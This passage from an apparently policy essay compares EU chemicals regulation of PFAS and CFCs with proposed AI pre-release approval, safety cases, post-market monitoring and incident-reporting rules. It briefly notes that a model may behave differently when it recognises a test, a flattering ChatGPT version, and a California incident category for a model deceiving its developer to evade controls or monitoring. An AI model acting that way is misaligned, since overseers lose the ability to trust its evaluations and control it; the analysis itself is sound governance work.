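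Scientists also took a long time to establish some of the harm. Studies found that children with more PFAS in their blood produced fewer antibodies after some vaccinations. An ordinary 90-day study would miss this because the rats are not vaccinated. Still, 3M had some warning from an unpublished 90-day study of monkeys, done for the company in 1978, that recorded damage to immune tissue.

The new endpoint greatly reduced the amount of PFAS that regulators consider safe. In 2008 Europe's food safety agency relied on animal tests and set a tolerable intake for PFOS of 150 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, or 1,050 per week. In 2020 it used the vaccine findings and set a weekly limit of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram for PFOS, PFOA and two other PFAS combined. For PFOS, the new limit is more than 200 times stricter.

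EU food limits for PFAS still allow people to exceed the tolerable weekly intake. *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that EU auditors calculated someone could do so by eating just 7 grams of anchovies or three eggs, if the food contained the maximum PFAS the law permits.

### PFAS under REACH

The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006, just before REACH took effect. PFOA, which was still in use then, shows that a chemical can pass a required test and yet have the property the test is meant to detect.

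REACH's lists of endpoints include bioaccumulation, the build-up of a chemical in living things. In the standard test, researchers keep fish in water containing the chemical and measure the ratio of its concentration in the fish to its concentration in the water. The chemical counts as bioaccumulative if the ratio is above 2,000. PFOA's ratio is far lower because fish can get rid of it through their gills. People, who have no gills, take several years to clear half of the PFOA in their bodies.

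A company could therefore have run the required test correctly and reported that PFOA did not build up. In 2013, after PFOA had been in human blood for decades, the authorities concluded that it did build up and put it on the list of substances of very high concern. They could do so because REACH allows them to consider other evidence, in this case measurements from people and other air-breathing animals.

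The European Court of Auditors concluded in November 2026 that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, and that the principle of "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for these chemicals. The exemption for polymers probably explains part of this, since Teflon and similar plastics are polymers. The one-tonne threshold probably does too, since companies sell some specialised PFAS in small amounts.

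Enforcement is another weakness. A third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

### When a substitute is also harmful

As the makers of PFOA phased it out, DuPont replaced it with a shorter molecule known as GenX. GenX leaves the body faster than PFOA, but it is very persistent and moves easily through water, which makes it difficult to remove from drinking water. ECHA added it to the list of substances of very high concern in 2019.

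Dosunmu and colleagues report that many replacements for PFOS and PFOA are less toxic and less likely to build up in the body. But companies often have to use more of them to get the same effect, because a chain of eight carbon atoms works best. The switch may still have been an improvement, though its size is hard to judge without better data on the replacements.

The same thing happened outside the PFAS family. An EU ban on bisphenol A (BPA) in the heat-sensitive paper used for till receipts took effect in January 2020. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative. Three years later ECHA listed bisphenol S as well, because it disrupts hormones and harms reproduction.

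Chemists use the term *regrettable substitution* for replacing a hazardous chemical with another that turns out to be hazardous too. Restricting chemicals one by one encourages this, because the easiest replacement for a banned molecule is usually the most similar one, which works in the same machines and recipes. The replacement may also share the hazard, but there will be no evidence of it if nobody has studied the chemical.

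### Restricting the whole family

Restricting one PFAS in the EU takes an average of five years, according to the European Court of Auditors. Even if the authorities could handle 20 at a time, they would need 350 years to restrict the 1,400 in use.

A group restriction avoids this by covering related substances together. The EU recently did this on a small scale when it added a family of PFAS with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent organic pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026). A much larger proposal now under discussion would restrict nearly all PFAS in nearly all uses. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden submitted it in early 2023. Estimates of how many substances it covers range from about 10,000 to the 14,000 given in CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

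The proposal relies heavily on persistence, which nearly all PFAS or their breakdown products share. A persistent chemical accumulates in the environment for as long as companies release it, and it is hard to remove. If scientists discover a new harm in 20 years, people will still be exposed to what companies release today. A regulator can therefore have good reason to restrict such a chemical before anyone knows exactly what it does to people.

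The main objection is that PFAS differ a lot. Some build up in the body and others hardly do, and a surgeon may have no good alternative to a medical device that contains PFAS. The public consultation received more than 5,600 comments, and in August 2025 ECHA published a revised version of the proposal. Its options include a full ban, temporary exemptions, and continued use under controlled conditions.

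ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026 and concluded that existing measures were insufficient. Its socio-economic committee followed on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the countries formally announced their plan, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Before any restriction can take effect, the Commission has to draft the law and put it to a vote of the member states. The legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

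The Commission told NewsIreland.EU that the proposal is unusually complex and needs a thorough assessment to be legally robust. That is fair, because companies will probably challenge the restriction in court. But this very large case has also held up smaller ones. Nobody has started a new procedure to restrict any other PFAS at EU level since the five countries made their proposal.

### Updates, suspicions and early warnings

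Chemicals law also requires a company to update its registration when it learns of a new risk, even one that the required tests do not look for. This would cover a finding like the damage to the monkeys' immune tissue. But officials can hardly enforce the duty when only the company has the evidence, and DuPont stayed silent for twenty years under a similar duty in American law.

The duty also gives companies no reason to look. In *Advancing REACH*, Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2021) found that REACH covers *emerging risks*, meaning those with an unusually high degree of uncertainty, in principle, but that companies still do better by not investigating them, because the wording is vague and ignoring it has no clear consequences. They propose requiring companies to consider emerging risks when they register a substance, and acknowledge that this would add costs for companies and authorities.

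In a substance evaluation, officials can ask for almost any test if they have grounds for concern. For example, once studies had linked PFOS to weaker vaccine responses, they could have asked the maker of a new PFAS for data on antibodies. This method works well when a substance resembles a known hazard, but someone has to discover that hazard first.

Führ and colleagues also found that the law lets authorities propose a restriction on the basis of an emerging risk but has no clear criteria for how much uncertainty is acceptable. A member state could spend years on a dossier without knowing whether incomplete evidence would be enough, so it has good reason to choose an easier case.

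Early-warning systems are meant to find the first case sooner. Laboratories can now screen blood or river water for unfamiliar substances instead of measuring only those on a list. A law the EU adopted in late 2025 brings together data from several agencies and sets up a system for collecting warning signals about chemicals.

The PFAS case shows why someone also has to follow up on signs of a hazard. In 1968 the American researcher Donald Taves reported an unexpected form of fluorine in human blood. By 1976 Taves and two colleagues had published evidence that it resembled PFOA and might come from commercial products. Anyone could read these papers, but regulators gave PFAS little attention until the late 1990s. Blood measurements also show only exposure, so officials would still have needed toxicity studies to assess harm, and 3M and DuPont had the best ones.

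### What a burden-shifting rule would have caught

Burden-shifting rules seem to give the regulator data and stop companies from profiting by refusing to test, but they don't seem to reveal kinds of harm that nobody has imagined. The history of three groups of chemicals is a reasonable test of this idea. The third group is CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer.

| Chemical | First evidence of possible harm | When authorities learned of it | First EU-wide or international restriction | Time from evidence to restriction |
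|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 1960s, in industry data on PFAS | 1998 | 2006 | About 40 years |
| PFOA | 1981 at the latest, at DuPont | 2001 | 2017 | About 36 years |
| CFCs | 1974, in a published paper | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years |

The dates are approximate, because the evidence built up gradually and the authorities had some of it earlier. Long delays are common. Dosunmu and colleagues cite a collection of 14 historical cases in which an effective response often came 30 to 100 years after the first warnings.

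For PFOS and PFOA, more than half of the delay passed before the regulator had the companies' evidence. If a law like REACH had existed and been enforced in the 1950s, it would probably have removed most of that part of the delay. Standard tests would have shown that PFOS does not break down and that it poisons animals. The fish test would have been misleading about PFOA, but rat studies would have found problems. Most of what regulators lacked on these two chemicals was data that companies already had or could easily have produced.

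The rest of the delay came after the authorities knew, and a duty to supply data does not make officials act on it. It was another eight years before the EU restricted PFOS and sixteen before it restricted PFOA.

CFCs are a much harder case. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they would have done well on nearly all of the health tests that REACH requires today. Their stability made them useful, but it also let them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first described this danger in 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs came into use.

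PFOS was thus mostly a known kind of hazard, while nobody had imagined the kind that CFCs posed. A regulator with a complete dossier on CFCs would have approved them. One who was wary of any gas released in large amounts that hardly breaks down might have hesitated, but would also have had to explain why people should keep using refrigerators that could poison them.

EU law now has a hazard class for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so a company with a new refrigerant has to consider that risk.

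## Requiring AI developers to show safety before release

None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. A law that required permission could borrow five parts from chemicals regulation: a trigger that doesn't depend on a known risk, a required set of tests, a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough, a decision by someone outside the company, and a default ban on release until that decision. REACH uses the last two in full only for the few substances that need authorisation.

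### Training computation in place of tonnage

Officials can check how many tonnes of a solvent a company makes without suspecting that the solvent is harmful. For AI, the usual substitute for tonnage is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 10^26. The developer can calculate this before training starts, when nobody can know what the model will be able to do.

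California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the advocacy group ARI proposes the same threshold for a federal law. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would place more duties on larger AI developers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 version required transparency and incident reports from anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, about five companies, had to hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing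 assessment. An earlier draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained the most advanced models without being subject to any requirements.

Tonnage roughly measures exposure, while training computation roughly measures hazard, because models trained with more computation can usually do more. A small model with a billion users falls below a computation threshold, and a huge one that only ten employees use is above it. The revenue tiers partly make up for this, since companies with more revenue usually have more users.

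A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models in two years with a quarter of the computation. A developer can also get much more out of a model after training by using more computation to run it. Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens for its attack on AES. At about two operations per parameter per token, the trillion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10^21 operations to write that many. That is one fifty-thousandth of the computation used to train it, so counting it toward a training threshold would make almost no difference.

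A computation threshold can still be a reasonable trigger, because it only determines which developers have to look for dangers. If it covers a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a worse mistake, so a regulator would need the power to add such models individually.

### Tests and a safety case

A required list of tests would stop developers from choosing which known dangers to measure and how hard to try. For example, a regulator could demand a test of cryptanalysis with at least 50 million tokens per task. It could also ask for scores at several smaller budgets, so that officials can see whether performance was still rising at the largest one. Like REACH's endpoints, though, the list could not include harms that nobody has imagined.

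A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to deal with whatever the list leaves out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics complained that detailed design rules did not make companies assess safety as a whole. Britain adopted safety cases for oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there must have its safety case accepted by the regulator before the platform may run.

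Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The *objective* is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The *argument* is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below red lines for dangerous capabilities. The *evidence* includes test results, reports by outside red-teamers and forecasts of how much the model might improve. The *scope* sets out who can use the model, with what safeguards, and for how long the case holds. The case allows for a year's expected progress in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer needs a new safety case.

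Use without incident could never establish on its own that the annual risk of catastrophe is as low as one in ten million, since by the rule of three that would take 30 million years. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the model lacks the necessary capabilities. For an undiscovered capability, the weak step is inferring that the model can't cause a catastrophe because it stays below the specified red lines. That inference holds only if the red lines cover every route to a catastrophe.

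In a safety case, the developer has to state and justify that step, which a company's safety framework can leave unstated. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. They could ask why the red lines for cyber offence cover break-ins and not attacks on ciphers, and having overlooked such attacks would be a poor justification. An outsider with different expertise therefore has a good chance of finding a known category that the developer has skipped, but a much smaller chance of finding one that neither of them has imagined.

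Safety cases can also give false comfort. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption.

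### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

A company that writes a safety case for its own board still judges itself. Carpenter and Ezell (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024) examine the alternative that many people have in mind when they call for an AI version of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Before the FDA decides on a drug, the company tests it on animals, then for basic toxicity in healthy people, then for safety and benefit in patients.

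The veto and the tests reinforce each other. The firm does more testing because the agency usually demands more evidence than the firm would want for itself. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge its next one. AI developers, which replace their best models every few months, would have a similar reason. Many weaker rules don't combine testing with a veto. For example, a 2023 American executive order required developers to report certain test results, but no official had to approve anything based on them.

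The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose a *presumption of unlawfulness* in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The developer would bear the full burden of persuasion, because a system would stay illegal if the evidence were unclear. But the developer would have to show only these five properties, and most of them suit systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants. A regulator would have to read "secure" very broadly for it to cover an undiscovered ability to break ciphers.

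Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires states to act against the possibility that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. If they are right, a government that does nothing is breaking the law. That would strengthen the case for some regulation, but a government could perhaps meet the duty without requiring approval for each model.

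OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) argues that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in cybersecurity and weapons defence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main body for evaluating frontier models. But even an expert evaluator can run out of time, so the effect of an approval rule depends on whether the developer may release the model once a deadline has passed. If it may, a shortage of evaluators favours the developer.

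ARI would let the government go to court to halt a model if other safeguards failed. But officials would need evidence of a serious threat, and they have none for a capability that nobody has discovered. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had much the same problem. A lack of evidence is a reason to wait only if the law prohibits release by default.

### The three American bills

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation that might slow AI down. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is typical of the later attitude. The opening section of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

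The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The scheme is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Because coverage depends on this known risk, a model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

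The scheme seems to have become less voluntary in practice than it is on paper. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, calls a standing government veto over new models "already the status quo". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes approval before release as the administration's current approach, and one of the bills now in Congress would put that approach into law. It also reports that the White House's AI task force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

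Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state laws, whereas the three main proposals under consideration in early December would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer would need before releasing a model.

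| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | What the developer needs before release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, introduced on 3 December | Approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | A model that meets government safety standards and that the Commerce Secretary has not blocked | Government evaluators inside the company |
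| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to a burden-shifting rule. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, announced it in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. How much of the burden it shifts depends on what the developer must show to get approval. If the developer only has to pass a set list of evaluations, it bears a burden of production, and a model that passes is approved even if it has an undiscovered capability that no evaluation covers. If the developer has to convince the regulator that the model is safe enough, officials can also refuse approval because the search for undiscovered capabilities was too short.

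The SAFE AI Act is stronger in other ways, and Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. But the emergency power applies to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to a sponsor quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Officials would struggle to show that a capability they did not know about posed such a danger.

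The SAFE AI Act would also let the government make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computation and other inputs that go into them. This less obvious provision may do more about undiscovered capabilities, because nobody has to name a danger to apply such a limit. Smaller steps between models would probably mean fewer surprises at each step and more time to find them, although a limit on growth in measured capabilities would not cover unmeasured ones.

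None of the three is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Two of the proposals also depend on outside organisations that barely exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, supervision of their work, and standard assurance levels so that readers know which conclusions an audit can support. A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lenient one, which is an argument for letting the regulator assign verifiers.

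### Where the comparison with chemicals holds

An AI model changes when its developer updates it, customers fine-tune it or someone connects it to new tools, whereas a toxicity study of benzene stays relevant because the molecule does not change. Carpenter and Ezell give the difficulty of defining the product as one of their main reasons for doubting that drug-style approval fits AI. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build it into an agent, and it is not obvious which should apply for approval.

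A regulator could approve a particular version of a model with particular tools, and require a new application after any large change. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that contain AI, where a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device and then make those changes without further approval. Such a rule would work reasonably well for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but badly for one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control what other people do to it.

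Toxicologists also have accepted methods for setting exposure limits from test results. They give groups of rats different daily doses and find the highest one that does no visible harm. If that is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a regulator might divide it by 10 because people could be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, giving a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The nearest equivalent in AI is a curve of test scores against token budgets, but there are no accepted factors for estimating harm to people from those scores.

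Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug can in theory go wrong in infinitely many ways, but that the list is usually manageable in practice. Regulators know, for instance, that many drugs strain the liver, and they have good ways to measure it. With AI, Carpenter and Ezell see *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning possible outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison between AI and drugs, though chemicals law has the same problem, since CFCs would have passed nearly all of its health tests.

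Safety testing could be much faster for AI models than for chemicals, though it would also need to be. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after its predecessor, while ECHA may take 180 days just to draft a decision on a testing proposal. A 90-day rat study takes 90 days however much the company spends, but a developer can run a thousand copies of a model side by side. With enough staff and computers, a regulator could do in a few weeks what takes toxicologists years, and most of that time would go to reading the results and arguing about them.

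Drug regulators also know when a trial is taking place, because it needs patients, clinics and a registration with the agency. An AI developer can run an evaluation ten times on its own machines and submit the result it likes best. An AI regulator would have to make companies register their tests beforehand, or run the tests itself. It would also have to decide whether to require approval for use inside the company. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the announcement, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that use.

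AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in two respects. First, an evaluator can test the same model that people will use, while a toxicologist has to rely on rats or fish, which is why PFOA looked harmless in the standard test for accumulation. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Second, regulators have only a few developers to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms. REACH, by contrast, covers tens of thousands of registrations.

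### Can anyone show that a model is safe?

A common objection to approval rules is that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous capability, since a low test score sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. If regulators required proof, they would approve nothing, and without that requirement approval would be a formality.

Drug makers face the same logical problem and handle it by making *bounded claims*. A company reports what happened to a few thousand patients who took a certain dose for a certain time, then asks for approval for similar patients, without proving that the medicine is harmless. An AI developer could likewise claim that twenty specialists, given two weeks and a stated amount of computation, could not get the model to complete any of a list of attacks. That claim is testable, and outsiders can argue about whether the specialists, the time and the list were adequate.

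A *safety margin* allows for foreseeable growth in a model's capabilities after the test. Suppose a model can carry out two-hour attacks when its developer applies for approval, and better prompting and tools double that length every four months. After a year, the model will be able to carry out 16-hour attacks. A regulator can approve it for a year if it considers attacks too dangerous only at 40 hours, but should refuse it or approve it for a shorter period if the threshold is ten hours.

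*Limited release* produces evidence that no laboratory can. Suppose the developer first offers the model to 1,000 vetted organisations, which together use it in 100,000 sessions a week. A behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 sessions would turn up about five times in the first week, while relatively few people are at risk. Users are also very good at discovering what a model can do, and a limited release keeps some of the discoveries that would be lost by withholding it entirely. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to partners was roughly a release of this kind, though the company limited access because of a capability it had already found.

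Limited release to vetted organisations is better at revealing common faults than rare abilities that appear only with deliberate prompting, because these organisations may never make the requests a criminal would make on the first day. This approach makes sense only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

A regulator can make a sensible decision without proof, so the objection does not defeat approval rules. But the remaining doubt is largest for kinds of capability nobody has imagined, and none of the three methods measures that doubt. Someone has to decide whether it is tolerable, and a risk-identification rule leaves that decision to the company that profits from the release.

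### The dispute over the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which appears in the EU's Code of Practice, allows action against a possible harm without full certainty. The UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 limits it to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to the weak version, since governments act without full certainty all the time. The strong version holds that an activity that might cause serious harm should not go ahead until its supporters show that it is safe. A presumption against releasing AI models applies this strong version.

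The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. A government that blocks nuclear power because of the risk of accidents may get more coal smoke instead. Delaying a new drug protects people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Similarly, if a regulator had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, its partners could not have used it to repair their software, and attackers might have found the same flaws by other means.

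Noah Sachs, also a legal scholar, replied in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He reads the principle as a *rebuttable presumption*, under which the government regulates a potentially serious risk by default unless whoever wants to create the risk shows that it is acceptable. This duty falls on the company that makes the product and not on every choice a government might make, so the principle does not forbid the government from leaving things as they are. An acceptable risk also does not have to be zero. American law already treats new drugs and pesticides this way, and companies still sell both.

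Sachs's reply deals well with the charge that the principle contradicts itself, but less well with Sunstein's practical worry, because delaying a useful model still harms the people it would have helped. A law can account for that harm by letting the developer cite the model's benefits in its case for release, as chemical companies can when they apply for authorisation under REACH. Officials would then weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain risks, which is much closer to what Sunstein wants.

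The two sides would still disagree about how much evidence of danger should trigger the presumption. Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk of extinction from AI is above zero. But that is a very low bar, since with enough imagination someone could describe such a risk from many ordinary technologies. Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on the enormous size of the harm, and Sunstein is more sympathetic to that point because he accepts special precautions against catastrophes.

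Nobody can show how much harm an undiscovered capability would do, so the evidence has to come from the whole class of products. Several of the most advanced models have surprised their own developers, and some of the surprises, such as cryptanalysis and automated exploits, could have been very harmful if misused. That seems enough to justify making the developers of similar models search harder for hidden capabilities. It is much less clear that it justifies keeping every such model off the market for months.

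### Cost, concentration and delay

Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. An AI developer would pay mainly for computation and specialists. A thousand searches as long as Anthropic's work on AES would cost $100 million, which is 1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years and 10% of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. Real requirements would probably cost less, but they would still take a much larger share of the smaller company's budget.

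This could leave the market to a few large developers, which may be one reason some of them have supported licensing. Third Way wants any vetting to be light enough not to deter responsible competition. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act help, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so each exemption also leaves a gap in oversight. A public laboratory that ran the expensive tests for smaller developers would reduce this conflict between safety and competition, at the taxpayer's expense.

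Delay is a smaller problem than it seems if reviews are short. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months. A 30-day review would delay each model by a month, but releases would still be four months apart, so progress wouldn't slow unless the review held up the training of the next model. With a 90-day review, the public would spend three-quarters of the time waiting for a better model that already existed. A foreign competitor without a review would gain the same three months.

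While a model awaits approval, its developer could keep using it internally, including to build the next one. A release rule that ignored internal use would therefore widen the gap between what the company can do and what everyone else can. Third Way proposes making decisions to block a model time-limited and reversible. This would help with delay, but if a block expires automatically, release becomes the default again.

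### One model under both rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in early 2027. The model can find weaknesses in ciphers, but the company hasn't tested for that ability. It can carry out 14-hour attacks on computer networks, but the company measured only two hours in its tests. It also has a dangerous ability of a kind nobody has imagined. Customers will later connect it to a new tool that lets it do harm it can't do today.

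The risk-identification rule in the table works like the EU's Code of Practice. The burden-shifting rule takes effect at 10^26 operations and requires tests that include cryptanalysis, a minimum token budget, an open-ended search, a safety case, a regulator's approval and a limited initial release. The comparison assumes that the company is honest and that officials check its work, which seems optimistic given the record of REACH.

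| Undiscovered capability | Under the risk-identification rule | Under the burden-shifting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known category, never tested: finding weaknesses in ciphers | The company can release the model without the test. A regulator might penalise it later, because cryptanalysis was foreseeable by 2027. | The model stays off the market until the company submits the test result, and the test probably reveals the skill. |
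| Tested but measured too low: 14-hour attacks | The company chooses the token budget, sees two hours and releases the model. Its safety margin may be too small. | The minimum budget brings out more of the skill. If scores are still rising when it runs out, the regulator can ask for more tests or refuse. |
| Category nobody imagined | The company breaks no rule and can release the model to everyone at once. | No required test covers it. The open-ended search might find it. If not, the regulator approves the model, and the first users may discover the ability while there are still few of them. |
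| Acquired after release: harm through a new tool | The company must reassess the model if it adds the tool itself or learns that customers are using the model very differently. | The approval covers certain tools and a margin for improvement. The company needs a new approval to go beyond them, but it may not notice what customers add. |

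## What happens when a capability is discovered after release

OpenAI was able to begin withdrawing an overly flattering version of ChatGPT three days after launch because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. A rare skill such as cryptanalysis would be much harder to notice. The developer might hear about it from a researcher, but a thief might find it first and keep it secret.

### Who notices

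The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to keep collecting information about a model's capabilities and effects after release, which it calls post-market monitoring. Its suggested methods include asking users for feedback, paying people who find faults, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing records of use while protecting privacy. Like the Code's open-ended testing, this monitoring concerns risks the company has already identified. But users may report strange behaviour that has nothing to do with those risks, so monitoring can also turn up a capability nobody imagined, provided someone at the company recognises what the report means.

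A company's staff can't read every conversation people have with its model. If people have a billion conversations in a week and 100 of them involve a dangerous new skill, a company that reviews a random million has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that human oversight may fail because the worst outcomes may be too rare to show up in a representative sample, and people may react too slowly when they do see one. Software can screen every conversation, but it works best when somebody has specified what to look for.

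Outside evaluators can search more deliberately. Under the Code, a company must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version matters because a model that refuses to attack a cipher may still be able to. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. But the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too.

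Other people can report directly to the authorities. California's emergency services office has a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that the EU has opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on other firms' models, and for whistleblowers.

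### What the developer has to report

Once a company knows about a new capability, its duties depend largely on whether the capability has already hurt anyone.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, updated model report | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds | A "reasonable amount of time", then five business days to give the finished update to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching the AI Act |
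| Code of Practice, serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved in serious harm | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
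| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reasonable belief that a "critical safety incident" has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

Only the duty to update the model report starts when a company learns of a new capability. If a company learns that its model can break a cipher, it has to revise its case for the model's safety and repeat its full risk assessment, even if nobody has misused the skill. The weakness is the vague deadline, which could let a company spend weeks deciding whether the discovery undermines its earlier reasoning.

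The Code's incident deadlines are much more precise, but they apply only once something has gone wrong. They start when the company establishes, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The initial report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. If the incident continues, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

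The American laws cover less. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from one of the catastrophes the law lists. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind requires no harm, but it concerns a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

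A developer that discovers its model can break a bank's encryption does not have to report this to California. It may not have to report anything even after a thief uses the model to steal $400 million, because the law's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. The duty to report within 24 hours also applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident.

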